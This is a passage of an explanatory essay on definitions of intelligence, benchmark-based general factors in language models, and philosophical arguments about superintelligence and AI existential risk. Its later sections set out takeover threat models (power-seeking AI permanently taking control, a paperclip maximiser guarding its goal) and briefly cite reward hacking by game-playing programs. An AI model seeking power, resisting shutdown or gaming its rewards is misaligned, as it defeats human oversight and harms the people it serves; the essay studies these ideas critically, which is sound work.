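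Daniel Story, a reader of Daily Nous, noticed that the commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics say that some of these tasks require a body, it attributes the objection to anthropocentric bias, even though its own definition refers to humans. The phrase "a human" is also ambiguous. If it covers everything that at least one human can do, no individual meets the standard. If it means one ordinary person, the standard is much lower, but we still need to know which person.

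Kenny Easwaran questioned the assumption that humans have general intelligence. Chen and his colleagues acknowledge the view that humans lack it, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Yann LeCun could accept their case for applying one standard to people and machines and still conclude that neither has general intelligence.

The commentary compares models' false statements, often called hallucinations, to people's false memories. Elisa Freschi objected that models make completely different kinds of mistakes from those humans make. Another commenter observed that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of their answers are unreliable, while a model's errors are harder to predict.

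Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that odd mistakes don't show a lack of intelligence. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but people fall for optical illusions that might seem just as ridiculous to a creature that wasn't fooled by them. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and expect a strange intelligence to be brilliant at some things and bad at others in patterns we don't recognise. This defends AI models against critics who seize on one silly error, but it also weakens the case for them, because success at a single task would also be weak evidence of intelligence.

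### Is there a general factor outside humans?

If different abilities were also correlated in animals or machines, we could learn more about an animal or machine from a few tests. Researchers have looked for such correlations by repeating Spearman's method with other populations.

In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, such as finding their way around and telling smells apart. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation. Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in 2017 and concluded that recent studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still needed to establish whether the factor reflected it.

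These findings suggest that the positive manifold isn't unique to humans, but they don't put mice and humans on one scale. A mouse one standard deviation above average is bright for a mouse, but the data provide no way to convert its score into a human one.

Comparing species raises a separate problem, because a species that is good at one task needn't be good at another, even if individual differences within each species follow a general factor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that many animals are very good at what their way of life requires and poor at other things that humans value.

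Language models are easier to study in large numbers because developers publish their benchmark scores. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with usually around half in people. Even so, they preferred to call the factor "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than the ability to solve new problems.

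Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Scores on all 28 pairs of the eight benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. For the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the *first principal component*, the weighted total of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, accounted for 90% of it.

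Some, but not all, of this comes from mixing old models with new ones, since later models are better than early ones at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, much as Spearman had removed the influence of age, the component still accounted for 77%.

He also argues that the general factor is weakening as companies build more specialised models. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. However, the last group contains only four models. Even if their scores on the four benchmarks were completely unrelated, the first component would typically account for about 60% of the variation. Krakauer says there are too few models to confirm the change. When he added models one at a time without discarding the old ones, the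 first component's share stayed above 90%.

His other evidence for specialisation has a similar weakness. After removing the general component from the five benchmarks, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But all five benchmarks had almost the same weight in that component, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must then be below it on others. With five tests, this alone makes the correlations average about −0.25. The differences between pairs of tests are more informative. Scores on two hard tests of mathematics and science were still positively correlated, as were scores on a test of simpler arithmetic problems and a test of programming. This may reflect a real division between kinds of ability, though Krakauer found that the first of these correlations almost disappeared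 in the later models.

### What do models have in common?

A general factor among models needn't come from a single capacity inside each of them. Developers train most language models on overlapping internet text, and most models use the same basic design. Companies also try to do well on all the benchmarks they know their customers and rivals look at. Any of these could produce positive correlations between scores on different benchmarks.

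The computing power used in training is another likely cause. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two studies in which models' abilities correlated highly with it. A company that spends ten times as much on training usually gets a model that is better at most things. The general factor could then largely measure how much each company spent, just as a general factor of house quality would largely measure how rich the owners were.

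The models in these studies are also not independent of one another. A company often releases several versions of a model, and counting each version separately is a bit like counting siblings as unrelated people. The evidence is therefore weaker than it would be from the same number of independent models.

The factor can still be useful. If current models tend to be good or bad at many things together, whatever the reason, a single number can summarise a good deal about them. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes such a number in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

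On this index, GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 that September, according to the organisation's page on the model. Small differences in score don't mean much. For example, Claude Fable 5 was less than a point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but the plausible range for each score was about six points wide.

The scores look like IQs, but a score of 130 doesn't mean that a model is as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 130, because the index only compares models with each other. To include people, researchers would have to give them the same benchmarks and show that the benchmarks measured the same ability in people and models. Tests of knowledge seem unlikely to measure the same ability in both, because a chemist has usually had less time than other people to study law, while a model can learn both subjects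 from the same training data.

### One definition, many scales

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a goal-based definition of intelligence doesn't give us a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a broader range of goals and environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to sort them into types and decide how much each type counts.

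They don't think using human performance as the standard solves the problem. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they can't spell, so it is unclear why humans should set the standard. Humans also depend on very particular surroundings, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Judging a self-driving car by how well it plays chess would be as unfair as a dolphin judging humans by how well they echolocate.

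Whether a machine or a person scores higher overall can depend on how the abilities are weighted. Suppose a machine scores 95, 20 and 90 on three abilities, and a person scores 60, 70 and 60. With equal weights, the machine averages 68.3 and the person 63.3. If the second ability counts double, the person averages 65 and the machine 56.3. The person scores higher whenever the second ability counts for more than 1.3 times as much as each of the others.

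Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that however the formula is refined, for instance by adding a penalty for serious weaknesses, another formula will always be about as plausible and give a very different result. Fourati's work supports them, since GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI on one formula and less than a quarter of the way on another.

Some comparisons are still possible. If the machine scored 95, 80 and 90, it would beat the person whatever weights we chose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than humans on almost any plausible measure. Their argument leaves an incomplete ranking, in which only some pairs have a clear order. A language model and a person probably have no clear order as long as each is much better than the other at something important.

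Factor analysis can set the weights without anyone having to judge which abilities matter. The more strongly a test correlates with the others, the more weight it gets. One simple method multiplies each score by the test's loading, which is its correlation with the common factor. If the three abilities had loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the machine would win by 68.6 to 63.3. This is a real answer to the objection that any weights are arbitrary, because the loadings come from data.

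But the loadings depend on who took the tests. If another population gave loadings of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, the person would score higher, 64.7 to 58.2. The loadings also depend on which tests are included. When Krakauer used four benchmarks, adding a new model hardly changed the weights. After he included a fifth benchmark of difficult science questions, adding a single model, DeepSeek V3, changed them much more, though the change was still not large.

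The method also gives no weight to an ability that doesn't vary across the population, because it can't correlate with anything. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing long-term memories. In a population of models that all scored zero, this ability would get no weight, even though Hendrycks and colleagues consider the lack of it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

If the weights came from human data, machines' scores would depend on how abilities vary among people, and weights from models would create the reverse problem. Combining the two groups doesn't help. If a hundred people all scored close to 60, 70 and 60 on three abilities, and a hundred machines all scored close to 95, 20 and 90, anyone with a high score on the first ability would almost certainly be a machine, and so would have a low score on the second. Those two abilities would correlate negatively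 in the combined data, even if they correlated positively within each group. The main factor in the combined data would mostly separate the machines from the people.

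## Which arguments about superintelligence depend on the definition?

The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity begins with a machine far more intelligent than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Without a common scale for people and machines, it is unclear what "far more intelligent" would mean, and several critics think the argument works only if the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through.

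Logicians call this *equivocation*. Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that crows have no dark feathers, because "light" refers to weight in the first premise and colour in the second. Someone defending an argument with this fault may still be able to repair it by using one meaning throughout and checking which steps still work.

### Fodor's three concepts

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor argues that the book relies on three different concepts of intelligence:

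- *Task performance*: being able to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do.
- *A single quantity*: an amount of general mental effectiveness, rather like IQ.
- *Means-ends reasoning*: skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to reach a goal.

The route from human-level AI to world domination then seems to need a different concept at different steps:

1. An AI becomes better than people at cognitive tasks, including designing AI (task performance).
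2. It improves itself, and the more intelligent it is, the faster its intelligence grows (a single quantity).
3. It becomes superb at strategy, persuasion, hacking and research, so nobody can stop it (task performance).
4. It uses this power for some bizarre goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips (means-ends reasoning).

The idea behind the first two steps goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. David Chalmers spells out the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2016). A machine more intelligent than people could design a better machine than people can. People designed the first machine, so it could design a better machine than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on, provided each machine does what it is capable of.

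This reasoning doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity, because "more intelligent" could mean better at every cognitive task. But it doesn't show that progress would be fast. If the first machine scored 100 on some test and its successors gained 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, each would beat the one before, but none would reach 200.

The speed comes from a further assumption, that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level. This gives the equation dI/dt = kI, where I is intelligence and k is a constant, and the result is exponential growth. Fodor objects that if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, there is no single quantity I to put into the equation. If intelligence is a single quantity like IQ, the equation makes sense, but a machine could have a lot of it and still be useless at building AI.

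One reader replied that several abilities could reinforce each other. Suppose an AI has a research skill of 10 and a programming skill of 10, and each skill rises every month by a tenth of the other's level. Both grow by 10% a month and pass 1,000 within 50 months, though neither is "intelligence". This resembles mutualism, the theory that children's abilities help each other grow. But if research helps programming and programming doesn't help research, research stays at 10 while programming gains one point a month and reaches only 60 after 50 months. Fodor answered that there could be dozens of abilities, some of which hold others back. He is right that exponential growth then isn't guaranteed, but it remains possible. Whether it happens depends on how the abilities affect one another, which we can't learn from a definition of intelligence.

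Fodor sums up his case by rating how likely four of Bostrom's outcomes would be under each concept. He calls these judgments vague and subjective.

| Outcome | Task performance | Single quantity | Means-ends reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Superhuman skill at strategy, hacking and so on | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
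| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No definition in the table makes all four outcomes likely, and Fodor considers this fatal to Bostrom's argument. That seems too strong. Bostrom could use the broad task-based definition throughout, since anything that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task must also be good at planning. He could then defend rapid growth and absurd goals as separate claims about such a machine. Each claim would need its own evidence, but he wouldn't be switching between definitions.

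The third step also has a gap that depends little on definitions. A machine could be better than any individual at every cognitive task and still be weaker than eight billion people with armies, power stations and other computers.

### Would a superintelligence reconsider its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar charge using only two concepts. They reduce the case for existential risk to two premises:

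- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They think the machine that escapes control has *general intelligence*, like a human's but greater, while the claim about goals is true of *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways of reaching whatever goals one has. They classify Legg and Hutter's definition and Russell's as instrumental.

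They then try using the same concept in both premises. If that concept is general intelligence, the claim about goals looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was worth doing, and stop. A machine with far more general intelligence than humans should be able to do the same.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, the loss of control looks doubtful instead. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, and they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. A dangerous program would have to take account of things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle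 to win the war. They think a program that could take in a wider context, as the general does, could also consider whether winning at Go matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who worry about superintelligence suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. They don't suppose that it would conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. This line between possible and impossible thoughts seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

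*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The program could consider all of these thoughts without accepting them. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could consider whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, because it has no other standard. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal.

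Häggström allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximiser adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal, and might offer a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung makes much the same distinction between ability and motive. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers without caring about what it morally ought to do. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, so it is compatible with a close link between intelligence and moral reasoning.

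This is a good answer to the charge of equivocation, though it works best for an agent with a single final goal. People have many goals and use some to judge others, as when a gambler quits for the sake of his family. If an AI had several competing goals, it might revise some too, and the result could be better or worse for us. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as for food and oxygen, which people don't revise, but that leaves out most of what people spend their lives pursuing.

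Müller and Cannon have another reply to Häggström if some goals are objectively better than others. Häggström concedes that his defence would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent that knew them would act on them. He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a stable goal like maximising paperclips is possible. He doubts that all three claims are true and concludes that some risk remains. "Some risk" could be one in a billion, but he gives a rough estimate of 10% for the next hundred years.

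*Moral internalism* is the claim that moral knowledge always motivates. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, as few as 6% or 7% could favour both views, and Dung thinks that believers in objective moral truth are less likely to be internalists.

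Dung argues that even internalism wouldn't protect anyone. Internalists say that someone who calls killing wrong but feels no motivation to avoid it isn't making a genuine moral judgment. If a machine calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist can deny that the machine made a genuine moral judgment, but that doesn't prevent the killing.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises a more damaging objection, that defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue that hostile AI is possible and then treat it as likely. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser may be possible in the same sense as a Nobel prizewinner who cares only about collecting bottle tops. To estimate the danger, we need to know which goals developers' methods tend to produce.

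Dung gives evidence that narrow AI systems can be skilled without having sensible goals. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding them, and a system can become very good at earning a reward that its designers specified badly. For example, some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game. Dung leaves open whether developers could also use almost any reward to train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks.

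### As many intelligences as goals

In 2022, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether superintelligence makes sense. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains Pinker's essay and Aaronson's reply.

Pinker defines intelligence as something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". This is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent, for example, can depend on whether the team wants to win or lose, and on whether it plays by professional or college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and therefore expects no omnipotent superintelligence and no existential threat, "just better and better gadgets".

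He is right to reject omnipotence, and the no free lunch theorem and Putnam's diagonal argument also count against it. But a system with many goals doesn't necessarily need a separate gadget for each. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, although a good move in one is meaningless in another.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. If it had the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Aaronson thinks that this AI and similar copies of other scientists and artists, all able to work together, would soon be the dominant intellectual force on earth, even though they couldn't achieve every possible goal.

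Pinker replied that Einstein wasn't brilliant at everything. In the early 1950s, Einstein claimed that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker saw little value in a machine that could make such pronouncements in seconds. Pinker also argued that speed doesn't help much with a search whose size grows exponentially. If each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible theories, a computer that runs a thousand times faster can search theories only about ten bits longer in the same time.

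Aaronson pointed out that this misses the point of the example, because the imaginary AI already has Einstein's talent for finding good theories without checking them all, and is then made faster.

Pinker's other point about speed is harder to answer. Scientists have to wait for experiments, however quickly they think. Suppose a project takes ten months of thinking and two months in the laboratory. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut the total to just over two months, making the project about six times as fast. That would still be a large advantage over a rival who needed the full year.

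The debate continued in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, where the writer Sarah Constantin asked why a machine couldn't have much more of the g factor than any human, given that Pinker accepts g is real. Pinker answered that g describes differences among people and has no bearing on AI. He compared it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, he argued, but this doesn't tell us how bodies work, and imagining a super-athlete won't help anyone build one.

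This is the right answer to Constantin's question, for the same reason that nobody knows what an IQ of 900 would mean. It doesn't answer Aaronson, who didn't rely on g. He asked what would happen when machines could do everything important that people can do, "much better than we can". He saw no reason to think the human brain was near the physical limit, since it had to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy. He thought the debate required only a machine with that large an advantage, and that whether engineers could build one was a question about technology.

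### What has happened since 2022?

Some of their expectations were specific enough to check against later events. Pinker wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could imitate them. He blamed its design, which extrapolates text without representing anyone's intentions. Many people now use its successors for these jobs. He also doubted that larger models would stop making the kinds of blunders critics had found in GPT-3. Later models have avoided many of them, but developers changed the training methods as well as the size, so the improvement can't be credited to size alone.

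Pinker thought AI was years, if not decades, from driving better than people. Aaronson thought the best prototypes were already nearly as safe as human drivers, at least within a carefully mapped city. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which fits Aaronson's more limited claim but doesn't show that the cars could drive anywhere a person can.

Aaronson expected people to know much more by 2030 about whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs and scientific hypotheses. In mathematics, the evidence so far supports the optimists. For example, an amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem. Pinker's prediction of ever better gadgets has been less accurate, because the most widely used AI systems are single models that write, program and do mathematics. But nothing has yet tested Aaronson's claim about a whole society of artificial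 geniuses, or Pinker's claim that experiments would limit them.

### The argument without "intelligence"

One can argue that AI could be dangerous without assuming a machine that is optimal in all environments, or even a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confers significant power in today's world, that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would achieve. His examples of such tasks include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. One system needn't do them all, since many smaller ones could work together.

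With some help from the outline in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), the argument becomes:

1. People will be able to build systems with these three properties, and will be able to afford them.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with what people want, and will seek power to achieve them.
3. People will fail to stop them, and together they will permanently take control away from humanity.
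4. This would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument doesn't use the word "intelligence", so the word's meaning can't shift. It also doesn't depend on measuring people and machines on a single scale. A machine that is very bad at poetry and cooking could still be dangerous if it were good enough at hacking and strategy. Dung similarly concedes in a footnote that an AI might plausibly overpower humanity by being superior in some strategically important domains.

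Carlsmith's definition still doesn't specify how many of these tasks a system must be better at, or by how much, and he notes that the tasks that bring power can change with society and technology. If every bank had an AI to defend it, an AI that could outwit human security staff might still fail to break in. The argument also may not need a system that beats the best humans. Ten thousand copies of a competent hacker, working day and night, could be more dangerous than one brilliant hacker.

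The disagreement between Müller and Cannon and their critics also remains, but it is now about how particular systems behave, which researchers can study. A system that understands what power would achieve has the wide view that Müller and Cannon associate with general intelligence, so they can still ask why it wouldn't reconsider its goals.

The new argument requires evidence that the old one didn't seem to need, and high scores on puzzles aren't enough. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games quickly. But winning these games doesn't give anyone power, and they are much simpler than the work of a laboratory or a government.

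The most relevant measurement for AI research would be how much faster a laboratory makes progress with its AI systems than without them. The share of code that AI writes would be a poor substitute, because people might still choose the experiments and notice when the results make no sense. For hacking, researchers would need to test systems against realistic networks whose defenders were also using AI. Success in a simulated network would show real skill, but its defences might be weaker than those of real networks. Neither kind of test would show whether a system aimed to gain power, so researchers would also need evidence about its goals.

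### Which arguments survive?

The argument for explosive growth equivocates if it relies only on a machine being better than people at every cognitive task. The argument that a machine with an enormous IQ could do anything also equivocates, because it treats IQ, which ranks people, as a general ability to achieve goals. Pinker makes a similar mistake in the other direction when he argues that machines pose no existential threat because an omnipotent machine is impossible, since a machine could pose such a threat without being omnipotent.

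The self-improvement argument still holds as a claim that AI systems will speed up the work of building better ones, though estimating the rate requires data. The claim that people could lose control also holds if it refers to AI systems having an advantage at tasks that confer power. The orthogonality thesis still holds as a claim about what is possible, unless Häggström's three conditions about morality are all true.

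Other disputes do not depend on the definition of intelligence. People who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether training will give AI systems harmful goals, whether experiments will limit the pace of science, and whether governments and companies would notice a dangerous system in time to stop it.

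## Is intelligence discovered or stipulated?

Researchers have chosen their definitions of intelligence rather than discovering what it is, the way chemists discovered what water is. Some arguments about superintelligence depend on which definition they chose. But the choice isn't arbitrary, because facts can make one definition more useful than another.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave an influential account of how to make such a choice. He used the term *explication* for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves science better. Carnap (1950) described this process in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* in order to explicate "probability". He thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication was right or wrong, since the everyday concept is too vague to settle the matter. In his view, we can only ask whether it is satisfactory, and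 whether it is more so than its rivals.

### How whales stopped being fish

People once used "fish" for more or less any animal that lives in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *Piscis*, that excludes both. Whales are warm-blooded and breathe air, unlike many other sea animals, so you can infer much more about an animal from its belonging to *Piscis* than from its living in the sea. This gave zoologists a good reason to change the concept, but a whaler who kept calling whales fish wasn't making a factual mistake.

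Carnap set out four requirements for an explication:

- *Similarity*: it can replace the everyday concept in most cases, though considerable differences are allowed.
- *Exactness*: the rules for using it are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- *Fruitfulness*: scientists can use it to state many general laws or, if it is a concept of logic, to prove many theorems.
- *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

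Simplicity matters least, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that were otherwise equally good. Piscis is somewhat less similar to the everyday concept of fish, but more fruitful. Many biologists have abandoned Piscis too, because they now classify animals by ancestry, and a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon.

Some explications succeed so well that they look like discoveries. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) gives the example of an effective procedure, a method that someone could follow mechanically. Alan Turing explicated this idea with his imaginary machines. Other mathematicians of the 1930s proposed definitions that looked quite different, yet they all turned out to cover exactly the same functions. It is harder to explicate a *feasible* procedure, one that people could carry out in practice. The usual proposal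 is that the number of steps must grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. But this would count a procedure as feasible even if its steps grew as the hundredth power of the input size, so that an input of size 10 needed 10^100 steps.

Intelligence, like feasibility, is more stipulated than discovered. Rival definitions classify bacteria, lookup tables and slow learners differently, so there is no sign that they all describe the same thing.

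### Applying the criteria

The table applies Carnap's requirements to the most developed goal-based definition, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, and to the most developed empirical concept, the g factor.

| | Universal intelligence | The g factor |
|---|---|---|
| **Similarity** | Fair. It covers animals and machines, as ordinary speech does, but gives credit to a giant table of answers and little to a clever agent that ignores the reward. | Fair for people. It partly matches whom teachers and others consider bright, but leaves out good judgment and whatever everyone shares. |
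| **Exactness** | High once someone picks a reference machine, but another machine can reverse the ranking. | High once someone picks the tests and the population, but g changes with both. |
| **Fruitfulness** | Many theorems, few findings about actual minds. | Many findings about people, little explanation of them, and uncertain use elsewhere. |
| **Simplicity** | High. It needs one sentence, or one formula. | Lower. It needs a varied set of tests, a large sample and a statistical model. |

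The *Flynn effect* is another problem for the claim that test scores resemble everyday intelligence. James Flynn found that scores had been rising by 5 to 25 points a generation. If the rise were 15 points, an average person from two generations ago would score only 70 by today's standards, and few people think their grandparents were that much less intelligent. The g factor avoids this problem only because it does not depend on the general level of scores.

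The two approaches differ most in fruitfulness. Carnap considered an empirical concept fruitful if it yields laws and a logical concept fruitful if it yields theorems. The empirical approach has produced mainly laws, and the goal-based approach mainly theorems. Pei Wang argues that any theory of AI has empirical content, so we shouldn't judge it as pure mathematics. If he is right, proofs about AIXI matter less than the positive manifold, at least to someone who wants to understand existing minds.

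To be useful, a precisely measured quantity must also be related to other things. Carnap mentioned psychologists who had defined a quantity by an exact description of a test, failed to find laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it. The g factor does correlate with other things, including job performance, though that correlation is lower than psychologists once thought. Researchers haven't yet shown that scores on tests based on universal intelligence are related to other things in this way.

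### What Wang and Chen did with them

Wang distinguishes a *dictionary definition*, which reports how people use a word, from a *working definition*, which sets a goal for research. He judges working definitions by Carnap's criteria. For him, a fruitful definition of intelligence should help people decide how to build an AI, including which features of the human mind to leave out.

Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition but finds it weaker on similarity and fruitfulness. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out the resources an agent uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people don't usually call it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best. He prefers his own definition, which requires adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

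A definition may be simpler than its rival but less fruitful, and Wang acknowledges that researchers weigh the criteria "subjectively". He concludes that no working definition of AI is correct, though some are better than others. He doubts that researchers could combine them all the way blind men could combine what each has felt of an elephant. He compares the definitions to views of a mountain that looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. A system that copies the brain's structure and one that solves the most problems would need different designs.

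Joseph Chen wants one definition that allows a fair comparison between people and AI. He uses Carnap's criteria to judge six candidates: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. He likes prediction best. It is easy to check whether a prediction came true, and many intelligence tests already involve continuing a sequence of numbers or shapes.

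But Chen doesn't think prediction alone is enough for intelligence. A weather-forecasting system predicts well, and most people wouldn't call it intelligent. Two people may both expect rain, though only one takes an umbrella. Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". In one of his examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One cuts down on oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out. Chen considers the second more intelligent.

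The second half of his definition usefully excludes lucky success, because the benefit has to come from the prediction. It also seems to exclude Ned Block's table of conversations, which supplies a reply without predicting anything.

### Do Chen's criteria favour his answer?

Chen's criteria favor prediction to some extent, partly because he changes what Carnap meant by fruitfulness. Carnap considered a concept fruitful if it helped to formulate many laws or theorems. Chen considers whether researchers can test a definition affordably and whether test results match real-world performance. Both requirements are sensible, but they suit prediction especially well. By Carnap's own standard, IQ would probably have ranked first of the six, since psychologists have found far more regularities with it than with any of the others.

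Chen also holds that exactness requires words to mean the same thing for people and machines. This requirement follows from his aim of comparing the two, but it puts any concept drawn from human data at a disadvantage from the start.

Chen then applies the criteria less strictly to his own proposal. He objects to "complex problems" because "complex" is vague, and to reward because people value the same reward differently. His own term, "benefit", has both faults. He accepts that two observers could disagree about whether an animal benefits from licking its wound, but replies that everyday ideas of intelligence are also partly subjective. One could defend reward in the same way. He also argues that his definition is exact because it captures more of how humans predict, but that is an argument about similarity.

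Chen also treats at least one of the rival definitions unfairly. He marks down learning efficiency for assuming unlimited data and computing power, citing Chollet, but Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for using more experience.

Chen's definition is meant to compare people with AI, so it is odd that he concludes that the AI agents now in wide business use can't count as intelligent and that researchers can't yet measure their intelligence. He thinks these agents mostly react to inputs and can't simulate possible futures or pursue a benefit. The claim about simulating futures is outdated, since GPT-6 Astra planned its moves in the games of ARC-AGI-3. AIXI, by contrast, fits his definition almost perfectly, because it chooses its actions by predicting their rewards.

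Chen's proposal may still be reasonable. But Carnap's criteria don't single it out, since another careful person could use them to defend Wang's definition, Chollet's or the g factor.

### Could research find out what intelligence is?

Carnap's approach leaves the choice of concept to scientists. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam defended a different view of words such as "water" and "gold". People point to clear examples, and the word refers to whatever those examples have in common, even if nobody yet knows what that is. Philosophers call such a category a *natural kind*. On this view, "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew about hydrogen.

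Temperature shows how research can correct everyday judgment. On a cold morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench because it conducts heat away from the hand faster, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Physicists later explained temperature by the motion of molecules, which connected it with pressure and other properties. Carnap counted this as a successful explication, and someone who holds the discovery view can say that physicists found out what temperature had been all along.

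If intelligence is something to be discovered, as temperature was, arguments about definitions are premature. Researchers should start with clear examples of intelligence, find the mechanism behind them, and then check whether bacteria and language models have that mechanism too. They might find that some of our present judgments about what is intelligent are wrong.

The g factor describes how people differ, so it doesn't identify what the examples share, even though it is the obvious candidate. Finding it also doesn't prove that a single cause exists. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) repeats the long-standing criticism that factor analysis can't exclude other explanations of the same correlations, such as mutualism.

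Prediction is another candidate. According to a theory called *predictive processing*, the brain's main job is to predict what is around it and correct its errors. Chen asks whether prediction and benefit might be the nature of intelligence and not just a convenient way to measure it. But almost any answer can count as a prediction, including an answer to a chess problem or a vocabulary question. A related theory holds that living things act to minimise surprise. A well-known puzzle for this theory is why anyone would leave a dark, empty room, where very little happens.

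A third possibility is that the mechanism is whatever the human brain does. Wang objects that this confuses flying with flying like a bird. An engineer who treated feathers as essential would never have built an aeroplane. The example can be taken further. Birds and aeroplanes both get lift from wings that push air downwards. Hot-air balloons stay up for a different reason, but people say they fly too. "Flight" names a result with more than one cause, and "intelligence" may do the same.

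No known mechanism underlies intelligence the way molecular motion underlies temperature. That could change, but until it does, anyone who needs a definition of intelligence has to choose one.

### Do definitions of intelligence contain value judgments?

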